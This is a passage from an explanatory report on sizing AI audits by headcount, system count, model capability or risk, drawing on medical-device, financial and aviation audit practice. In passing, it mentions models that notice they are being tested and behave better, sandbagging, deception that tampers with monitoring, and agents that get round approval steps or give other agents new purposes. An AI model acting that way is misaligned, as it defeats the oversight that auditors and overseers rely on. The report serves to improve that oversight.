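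The 15% rate has already proved hard to sustain. The original guidance let notified bodies go down to 5% in the first certification cycle, and a December 2024 revision allowed the lower rate until the whole guidance is rewritten (Van Garsse, *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*). At 5%, the maker of 100 devices would have five files reviewed after certification instead of 15. Judging whether any fixed percentage is sensible requires sampling theory, and so does judging the square-root rule that some certifiers use for sites (see "How many checks it takes to find a fault").

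Industry wants even less sampling. MedTech Europe (2025), which represents manufacturers, argues that notified bodies spend disproportionate time on the files of lower-risk diagnostic tests, and that annual surveillance and notices of changes do more for safety. The European Commission has proposed reviewing one representative file before certification for devices in the two medium-risk classes, and further files only where there is cause for concern. The TÜV Association replies that this would end systematic assessment. Neither association is neutral about how many files should be reviewed, since the TÜV Association's members sell the reviews and MedTech Europe's members pay for them.

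### One assessment for each high-risk system

The European Union's AI Act requires a separate assessment for each high-risk AI system. Before placing such a system on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A provider of any size with six high-risk systems needs six assessments. Tools that screen job applicants are high-risk ("The case for risk" explains the Act's classes).

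These duties have not started yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months for standalone high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

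Most standalone systems don't need assessment by an outside body. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas, including employment. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider must use a notified body unless it has applied recognised standards in full, in which case it may assess the system itself instead. AI inside a regulated product is assessed under that product's own law.

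If the example firm built the screening tool and offers it for use in the EU, it would need one conformity assessment, because the law requires one per system. The firm could do this assessment itself, with no outside audit. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent bias audit if the firm uses the tool to hire there.

If a vendor built the tool, the vendor is responsible for the assessment. But a firm that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties itself, as Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Someone at the example firm could cause this by using an office chatbot to screen CVs.

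### What counts as one system?

All these rules need a unit to count. The AI Act defines an AI system roughly as a machine that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition separates AI from ordinary software, but it doesn't show where one AI system stops and the next begins.

The example firm's six tools share a model, so they could be counted as one system with six uses or as six systems with one supplier. Under MDSAP's structure the choice matters less than it seems to, because the auditor checks management, purchasing and complaints once and repeats only the design work. The audit takes five days if the tools count as one system and eight if they count as six. The shared part of the audit should cover how the firm deals with its model supplier, since a fault in the model may affect all six tools (see "How many checks it takes to find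 a fault").

Frequent updates are harder to handle. If the firm changed one tool every week and each version counted as a new design, the repeated tasks would take about 31 auditor days a year for that tool alone. No one would pay for that, and most of the changes would be trivial. Under the AI Act, only a substantial modification calls for a new assessment. For systems that go on learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. At every surveillance audit, MDSAP auditors check how the manufacturer controls design changes. According to Chen, they now also verify that software changes stay within any plan that the FDA has approved in advance.

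This amounts to auditing the procedure for change instead of each change, and it works as long as the firm controls the changes. But when the supplier replaces the underlying model, all six tools may start behaving differently at once, and the firm may not have planned for it. The European sampling rule has a similar weakness if applied to AI. The notified body normally doesn't review a device a second time during the life of a certificate while other devices remain unsampled. A review of the screening tool in January may be out of date by March because the tool has changed.

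Some agents start other agents, so a firm might have one running at nine o'clock and 200 at noon, each with its own instructions. Device rules suggest a way to count them, because the 17 design tasks apply to a design, however many units are made. By that logic, the 200 agents are copies of one design. The comparison holds while they all do the same kind of job with the same permissions, but it fails if the first agent can give the others new purposes, because then no person decided what they were for. An auditor would do better to count the kinds of action the agents may take, such as issuing refunds or changing customer records, because the firm has to grant those permissions and can list them.

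### Merging and splitting

When a higher count costs the client more money, the client has a reason to lower it. Under the added-days method in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42006, the example firm's sixth system adds one or two days. If the firm presents the screening tool and its staff chatbot as a single "HR platform", the count falls to five and those days are not added. Under the MDSAP formula, the same relabelling saves only about 0.6 of a day.

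The AI Act can reward providers for merging systems or for splitting them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A provider with two high-risk tools might hope to pay that once by merging them. A provider with one high-risk function inside a large platform would rather split that function off so that the high-risk duties don't apply to the rest. The split may be honest and might make the risky part easier to inspect.

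The way regulators group products can change the count just as much. The TÜV Association proposes sorting medical devices by a coarser level of the official European catalogue, with 930 groups instead of the current 2,027. Many manufacturers would then need fewer files reviewed before certification, even though their devices would be the same.

Still, the catalogue gives some protection against manufacturers drawing their own boundaries. If the notified body finds a group too broad for a particular device, it may use a finer level where one exists, and it must record why it chose its samples. The AI Act's eight areas are too broad to give the same protection, since hiring, promotion and dismissal all fall under employment.

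It might be better to count two tools as one system when evidence about one is also evidence about the other. Matched CVs can reveal bias in the screening tool but nothing about a tool that summarises contracts, so those are two systems even if they share a model, a login page and a product name. Two offices that run the screening tool with the same settings are using one system. This test loses some of the simplicity that made headcount attractive, because the auditor has to understand the technology and two auditors may disagree.

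Even if the firm counts honestly, the formula gives every item the same weight. It allows 4.8 hours each for the design of the screening tool and for a tool that books meeting rooms. If the supplier's next model could do far more than the current one, the formula would still allow eight days for the firm's six systems.

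## The case for capability

The argument for setting audit effort mainly by capability is that what an auditor has to find out depends on what the underlying model can do. A count of tasks doesn't measure that.

### Why a more capable model takes more work

Each new ability gives the auditor something else to test. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models progressed from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to results on open mathematical problems. Auditors now have reason to build a mock company network and see whether a model can break in, a test they had no reason to run on early chatbots. If the model succeeds, the auditor then has to find out whether its safeguards would stop a malicious user from getting it to do the same thing.

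It also becomes harder to find where an ability ends. A failed test shows only that the model failed with that prompt, those tools and that much computing power. An auditor can stop early with a very weak model, because no amount of elicitation will turn it into a hacker. A strong model that fails a hard task may have needed only one better tool, so the auditor has to bring in people who know how to get the most out of it. (The evidence on this is in "Whether more testing of an AI model finds more".)

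A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" in coming models (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If he is right, the same tests will have a lower detection probability, and auditors will have to do more to keep it at its current level.

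None of this depends on how many people the developer employs. ISO/IEC 42006 gives a developer with 10,000 people in the AI life cycle more than twice as many base days as one with 100. If both had trained equally capable models, examining those models would take about the same amount of work.

Thousands of firms may also rent the same model. If 10,000 customers rely on it, a $1 million examination costs $100 per customer, and none of them could examine the model as well from outside. That is a good reason to concentrate audit effort on the model's developer.

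### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which translate this reasoning into amounts of audit effort. Several of its more than 40 contributors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to benefit from demand for audits.

A level describes how confident the auditor can be in the audit's conclusions.

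| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
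| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
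| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

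At higher levels, the auditor relies less on trust in the company. AAL-1 auditors run their own private tests but largely accept the company's statements. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a conclusion goes out of date quickly and covers little beyond the system tested.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests. They look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

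AAL-3 auditors review major training and release decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company has to pay them. AAL-4 auditors plan for a determined, well-funded cheater. Separate teams independently verify the findings, and auditors take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments may need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

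In January 2026, only AAL-1 was ready for use. According to the paper, AAL-2 would probably be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be ready in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon.

The paper gives its cost figures "with very high uncertainty". Its durations are in calendar time, which makes them hard to compare with a certifier's figures. A three-week audit is 15 audit days for one person and 150 for a team of ten. The paper lists what each level can detect but gives no detection probabilities, so a buyer can't tell how much more likely a $1 million audit is to find a given fault than a $500,000 one.

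### Which developers get which level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced part of it. They offer little more specific guidance because, they say, too many factors affect the choice. They also favour deeper audits where a mistaken audit would do more damage, or where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. In their scheme, then, capability sets the minimum level, and judgements about risk determine how far above it an audit should go.

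They define frontier AI in relative terms, as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They suggest that the most advanced group consist of companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time.

A relative definition keeps up with progress without anyone having to rewrite it. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid in December 2026 may drop out of the frontier a year later, even though it is just as capable as before. Auditing it would achieve little if defenders had adapted by then or many other models had the same ability. Neither is certain, though, and an older model may have far more users than it did when it was new.

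### Computing power as a stand-in

Lawmakers have mostly avoided measuring capability directly. Instead, they count the basic arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's AI Act treats models as general-purpose from 10²³ FLOP and gives their providers duties on transparency and copyright. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act treats a model as posing systemic risk, and its provider must also ensure that it is safe and secure. CSET's examples of models above this higher threshold include GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

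A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations. Like a headcount, the figure is available before the audit, but it is harder for an outsider to check. Brundage and colleagues say auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust the developer's figure.

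The bigger problem is that developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese trade-press report that carries his statement, says these included models that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, but that would only postpone the problem if training keeps getting more efficient.

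These thresholds also don't determine how much auditing is enough. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP falls into the same class as one trained with 50 times as much.

### What the EU Code asks of evaluators

The Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can sign voluntarily, goes into more detail. Independent experts chaired the drafting of its safety and security chapter. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they expected the chapter to apply to five to 15 providers and doubted that the 10²⁵ threshold would keep working.

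The chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out the main terms. Evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access is deeper than in AAL-1, where auditors work through an API and don't see activations.

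A developer is exempt from using external evaluators if someone has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if reasonable efforts to find evaluators have failed. The second exemption makes the amount of outside testing depend partly on the supply of qualified evaluators, because when there are few, more developers will be able to say that they looked and found nobody.

The Code also has a standard for elicitation, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If criminals could fine-tune the model and give it hacking tools, testers should too. This standard makes effort rise with capability without anyone setting a number, because better tools and techniques raise the state of the art. However, the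 text of the chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a developer use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Some developers have also set their own capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, describes how these work. The developer names in advance an ability that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to build and use a biological weapon. It also states when it will test for that ability and how the results will affect decisions about developing or releasing the model.

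In one such test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

A trial like this is slow and expensive, and many models don't need one. A cheap test is enough for a model that can't answer basic questions about the subject. If a model plainly outperforms experts, further proof of its ability adds little, and the money is better spent on testing the safeguards. The trial is most useful near the threshold, where cheap tests can be inconclusive. The effort needed to measure capability therefore doesn't simply rise with capability, although the effort needed for safeguards may well do so.

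### The dispute over perplexity

Setting audit effort by capability requires a measure of capability that developers can't easily dispute. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

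The proposal would set numerical limits on development that labs would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. An auditor who wanted to scale effort to capability would need the same kind of number, though the proposal isn't about audits.

To calculate it, the developer gives the model text that it has not seen in training and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the average

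*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A lower figure means better prediction. With natural logarithms, perplexity itself is *e* to the power *L*. OpenAI's figure has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is like going from a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.1.

Most of that fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November, and at the recent rate the loss would take about two and a half to four months to fall from there to that range.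 An audit table based on capability would need updating several times a year, whereas MD 5's table of audit days has lasted for years.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

First, loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the figures:

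| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If audit effort followed loss, GPT-4.5 would get the deepest audit of the four, and o3, the most capable, would get about the same as GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss also differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

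Kaplan's second objection is that the number is easy to game. A developer could change the last phase of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, to make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, since customers don't choose products by their loss. A developer that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

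*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. Anyone would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the training code and data and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden. If loss decided between AAL-1 and AAL-2, a developer that got away with such a trick would save at least $400,000 by the cost estimates above.

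The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. The evidence comes from four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In automated tests, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

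Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. If two models predict a word equally well, but one treats it as a single token and the other as two, the second model's loss per token is half as large. Davidmanheim argues that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove that distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

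Most of these critics still want developers to publish the figures, and Larsen and colleagues would support a limit based on them. Setting audit effort also takes less precision than setting a limit, since four broad grades can tolerate some error. But loss can't distinguish between models that are years apart in ability, so an index of what finished models can do is better. Kaplan would use one alongside tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have evaluators embedded in the companies check the results.

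An index score will be too low if the developer ran the tests carelessly or the model held back, and checking for this is part of an AAL-2 audit. The auditor may therefore need to do much of the deeper audit to learn whether the model needs one. The practical solution is to give every frontier model a basic examination and go deeper if the results are worrying or hard to interpret. Using AAL-1 as a minimum allows for this.

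### A weak model can still do harm

A hiring tool can reject applicants unfairly even if it runs on a small model from several years ago. Such a model can read and score a CV, and if it learned from biased hiring decisions, it may score women lower. It would still pass safety tests that check for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

If capability alone set audit effort, the example firm could cut its audit by moving its screening tool to a worse model. None of the EU's computing thresholds would apply to a small model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, but the applicants would be no safer, and they might be less safe if the weaker model misread more CVs.

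Defenders of capability thresholds can fairly reply that the thresholds exist for harms that only a very capable model makes possible, and that other laws cover hiring tools. But defenders who say this give up the claim that capability can set the effort for every AI audit. Capability is a good guide to how thoroughly auditors should examine a frontier model, but a poor one for auditing how people use it.

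### The developer's share and the firm's

The example firm's supplier bears nearly all the effort that capability calls for. It has to arrange and pay for tests of dangerous abilities, skilled elicitation, attacks on the model's safeguards and checks on who could steal the model. The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, "and not AI systems", so a firm that only builds tools on such a model has no duties under it. If the firm commissioned its own AAL-1 audit, it would pay $7,500 to $15,000 for each of its 40 AI staff, largely to repeat work that the supplier can do better.

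The firm is responsible for examining its own use of the model. It has to test the screening tool with matched CVs, check what each of the six tools may do, and repeat the relevant tests when the supplier changes the model. The supplier can't do this work because it doesn't know the firm's instructions, data or applicants.

The firm should also ask for the supplier's audit report and find out which version of the model it covers. Under AAL-1, the auditors may have tested a different version from the one the firm rents. AAL-2 includes a check for this.

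The supplier tests the model with its own choice of tools, but the firm may connect it to customer records, email or payments. A more capable model can do more with the same permissions, so an agent that used to stop at an approval step might now find a way around it. The firm therefore needs to review the permissions of all six tools when a much stronger model arrives, even if it has changed nothing itself.

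## The case for risk

Audits are meant to prevent harm, and headcount, the number of systems and a model's capability are only indirect guides to it. A fault that auditors miss in the example firm's room-booking tool may send two teams to the same room, while one they miss in the screening tool may lead the firm to turn away hundreds of qualified people. Because some missed faults do more harm than others, the argument for risk is that auditors should spend their next hour where the likelihood of harm times its severity is highest.

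This rule works in cases that the other three get wrong. Under it, a five-person company that makes implants gets a long audit, and a hiring tool doesn't get a lighter one just because it runs on a small, old model. The buyer also stops the audit once another hour would prevent less harm than it costs.

The value of an hour of auditing is the probability of a fault, times the harm if the fault goes unnoticed, times the amount by which the hour raises the probability of detecting it. If the auditor has no way to test for a grave risk, that risk doesn't justify more of the same tests.

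### The audit risk model

Auditors of company accounts have reasoned this way for decades. They want to keep down the chance of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning one big enough to matter to investors. They call this chance audit risk. Training notes for accountancy students, such as aCOWtancy's *ACCA AA Syllabus B. Planning And Risk Assessment*, give it as a formula:

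audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks then fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too, so it equals one minus the detection probability. The auditor can only estimate the first two, but can lower the third by testing more.

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. If inherent risk is 100% and control risk is 50%, detection risk may be 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%. If the first two multiply to 25%, it may be 20%. The auditor needs a 90% chance of catching a misstatement in the first company and only 80% in the second. ("How many checks it takes to find a fault" turns such figures into sample sizes.)

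Both round numbers in the first case are conventions. An appendix to SAS 39, an American sampling standard from 1981, used 5% as an illustration, and auditors adopted it. They often set inherent risk at 100% because it is hard to estimate, although experience suggests it is much lower. The current American standard, *AS 1101* from the PCAOB, which regulates listed companies' auditors, gives no figures, only how the quantities are related. When the risk of misstatement is higher, detection risk must be lower and the auditor needs more evidence.

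In both cases the audit risk is 5%, but more than 5% of approved accounts are wrong. If the auditor raises no false alarms, 55 of every 100 audits in the first case end in approval, and five of those 55 sets of accounts, or about 9%, contain a misstatement. In the second case it is five in 80, or about 6%. To bring the chance of a fault after a clean report down to 5%, a buyer needs detection probabilities of about 95% and 84%, rather than 90% and 80%.

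The formula has no term for severity. Financial auditors account for severity when they set the threshold for what counts as material. For AI systems that do very different amounts of harm, the simplest approach is to vary the target audit risk. The example firm might accept an audit risk of 5% for the screening tool and 20% for the room-booking tool. If inherent and control risk multiply to 25% for both, the auditor needs an 80% chance of catching a fault in the screening tool and a 20% chance in the room-booking tool.

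### Days, discounts and objectives

The IAF's rules on audit time, MD 5, include risk in the table for workplace safety audits. Each row covers a band of headcount (see "The case for headcount") and gives three audit times, one for each level of risk.

| People | Low risk, days | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 26–45 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 86–125 | 5.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 20 | 27 | 34 |

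A construction company with 40 people gets seven days of audit, while a bank branch of the same size gets four. At low risk, the branch would need at least 176 people to get seven days. Risk also changes how the auditor works. In a safety audit, the auditor can't check the controls on physical hazards remotely, and the first certification cycle must cover a shift during office hours and a shift outside them.

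The client's business sector normally determines the column. The certifier may choose a lower one for a particular client, such as a shipbuilder that makes only small carbon-fibre boats, but must document the reason.

For quality audits, MD 5 uses three risk categories to justify adding or subtracting time, instead of risk columns. An activity is high-risk if failure could cause economic catastrophe or put life at risk, and low-risk if failure is unlikely to cause injury or illness. Office services, education and retailing are among the low-risk examples. By this definition, an employer whose software wrongly rejects thousands of applicants is a low-risk client and may get a shorter audit. For these categories to be useful for AI, certifiers need a definition of harm that includes lost jobs and discrimination.

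MDSAP, the audit programme for medical devices, shortens audits for small manufacturers unless their products are high-risk. High-risk products include most tests that patients use at home and software that controls radiation-emitting devices. Some production methods, such as sterilising devices in-house, also rule out the reduction. The reduction is largest for the smallest firms, so losing it lengthens their audits the most. In MD 5's safety table, by contrast, the difference in audit time between high and low risk is smallest for the smallest firms, at half a day. MDSAP's approach seems sounder, because a tiny firm can make a very dangerous product.

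Aviation has the most detailed scheme. DO-178C, the software standard published in 2011 by the American aviation standards body RTCA, requires developers to show the certifying authority that they have met a set of objectives. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Of which verified independently |
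|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Between levels C and A, the total number of objectives rises by only nine, but the number that someone other than the original developer must verify rises sixfold. The tests must also be more thorough. At level C they must run every statement in the code. At level B they must also make every decision come out both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

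DO-178C sets a program's level by severity alone, and the level does not represent a failure rate, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a design error remains in a program. The chance of many faults in AI systems can't be reliably estimated either.

### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sorts most AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, adds a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems are subject to the heaviest requirements short of a ban, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots and systems that generate realistic media are subject to transparency requirements, such as telling people they are dealing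 with AI. Most other systems, like the room-booking tool, have almost no specific requirements.

Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or be such a product itself. It can also have a use on a list that covers eight areas, from biometrics and critical infrastructure to policing and the courts. The list, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's collection of the Act's documents, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications".

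A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task like sorting incoming documents by type. The example firm's screening tool is very unlikely to qualify for this exception. In its guidance on the high-risk rules, the European Commission concludes that the exception doesn't cover a system that a public employment agency uses to rank candidates for vacancies, because the rankings directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers.

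The classes determine a provider's duties, but not the amount of outside auditing required. The provider of a screening tool normally assesses it without an outside body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Commission may change this for employment and the other listed areas. It would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

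The high-risk class is also broad. A tool that ranks 50 applicants a year is in the same class as one that ranks five million, though the second can do far more harm. The amended Act lets providers adapt their quality management to their size, so a small provider may keep simpler records, but the rigour and level of protection must stay the same.

### Risk-based internal audit

Guidance on AI audits has begun to tie their scope and frequency to risk. ISO/IEC 42006 bases its figure for audit effort on headcount and uses risk mainly to adjust it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes risk the basis of the whole audit plan.

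An internal audit department belongs to the company but reports to its board. Gomez and colleagues adapt a method from other industries in which the department first lists what could go wrong and scores each risk by likelihood and impact. It then traces how each harm could happen and which controls guard against it. Those controls become the candidates for audit. Most of the effort goes to the areas with the highest residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for how well the controls work.

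The paper's illustrative plan for a frontier developer starts from the risk that outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. It allots 100 days to checking the company's tests of the model's hacking ability, 100 days to the filters that block dangerous output, and 80 days to incident response. Scores in the accompanying risk register run from 8 to 15, but the paper gives no rule for converting a score into days, so someone still has to judge whether a control deserves 100 days or 50.

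The conventions for how often to audit are clearer. Across industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. An 80-day review therefore takes 80 days a year in a high-risk area, but averages about 27 days a year in a low-risk area reviewed every three years.

At a frontier developer, risks can change too quickly for even a yearly audit cycle. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Gomez and colleagues suggest repeating the most urgent audits every three to six months after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capability, and keeping some capacity for unplanned reviews lasting six to eight weeks. They also suggest updating the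 audit plan during the year, which mostly takes the chief auditor's time.

Audit findings go out of date at different speeds. New ways of getting round a model's safeguards can quickly undermine a test of the model, while a finding about who may approve a release can hold for years. Two equally risky areas may therefore need audits at different intervals.

### Most of the days go to one tool

Under the guidance in ISO/IEC 42006, the screening tool adds at most two days to the example firm's audit of about 15 days. An auditor who allocated time according to risk would divide it very differently.

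Suppose ten days remain for auditing the six systems individually after checking what they share. Suppose also that the expected harm from a fault in the screening tool is 64 times that from a fault in any of the other five, and that each day spent on a system halves the chance of missing its faults. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. If the expected harm from each of the other five systems counts as 1, the total for all six is 69 before any of the ten days are spent.

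| How the auditor divides ten days | Screening tool, days | Each other tool, days | Expected harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| In proportion to harm | 9.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| To miss the least harm | 6.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Under the best plan, auditors spend two-thirds of their time on the screening tool and miss less than a fifth as much harm as they would with an equal split. They don't spend 64 times as long on that tool as on the others, because they find less with each extra day. Under these assumptions, every doubling of the stakes justifies one more day of auditing.

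Besides running matched CVs, the auditor could use those days to examine why the tool rejected people and whether a recruiter ever overrules it. The auditor should spend part of the half-day or so for each other tool confirming that nobody has started using it for something riskier.

### Multiplying rough ratings

In practice, nobody knows that the screening tool's stakes are 64 times higher. Companies rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, which can put risks in the wrong order. A likely but minor fault rated 4 × 2 scores 8, and an unlikely but disastrous one rated 1 × 5 scores 5. If the first has a 50% chance of costing €10,000 and the second a 1% chance of costing €10 million, the expected losses are €5,000 and €100,000, so the fault with the lower score is 20 times worse. In an illustrative register from Gomez and colleagues, an AI-enabled cyberattack, the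 theft of a model by a state and help with weapons of mass destruction all score 15, so a board can't tell from the score which is more likely and which is worse.

The audit risk model has the same weakness. If an auditor can say only that inherent risk is between 50% and 100% and control risk is between 25% and 75%, the product of the two is anywhere from 12.5% to 75%. For a 5% target, the permitted detection risk then ranges from 40% to about 7%, so the audit could be a brief check or a very thorough one.

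Defenders of risk-based auditing can reply that dividing up the time doesn't take much precision. If the auditor in the example believed that the screening tool's stakes were 32 times higher when they were really 64 times higher, the tool would get 5.8 days instead of 6.7, and the audit would miss only about 4% more harm. MD 5 makes do with three columns and DO-178C with five levels. A rough ranking is enough, provided that it isn't badly wrong. An auditor who took the screening tool for an ordinary one would divide the days equally and miss nearly six times as much harm as the best plan. ("Whether risk can be rated before the audit" examines how reliable such ratings are.)

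The reply works better for dividing a fixed number of audit days than for deciding how many to buy. That decision requires some idea of the actual harm, which a ranking doesn't provide.

### Small harms that add up

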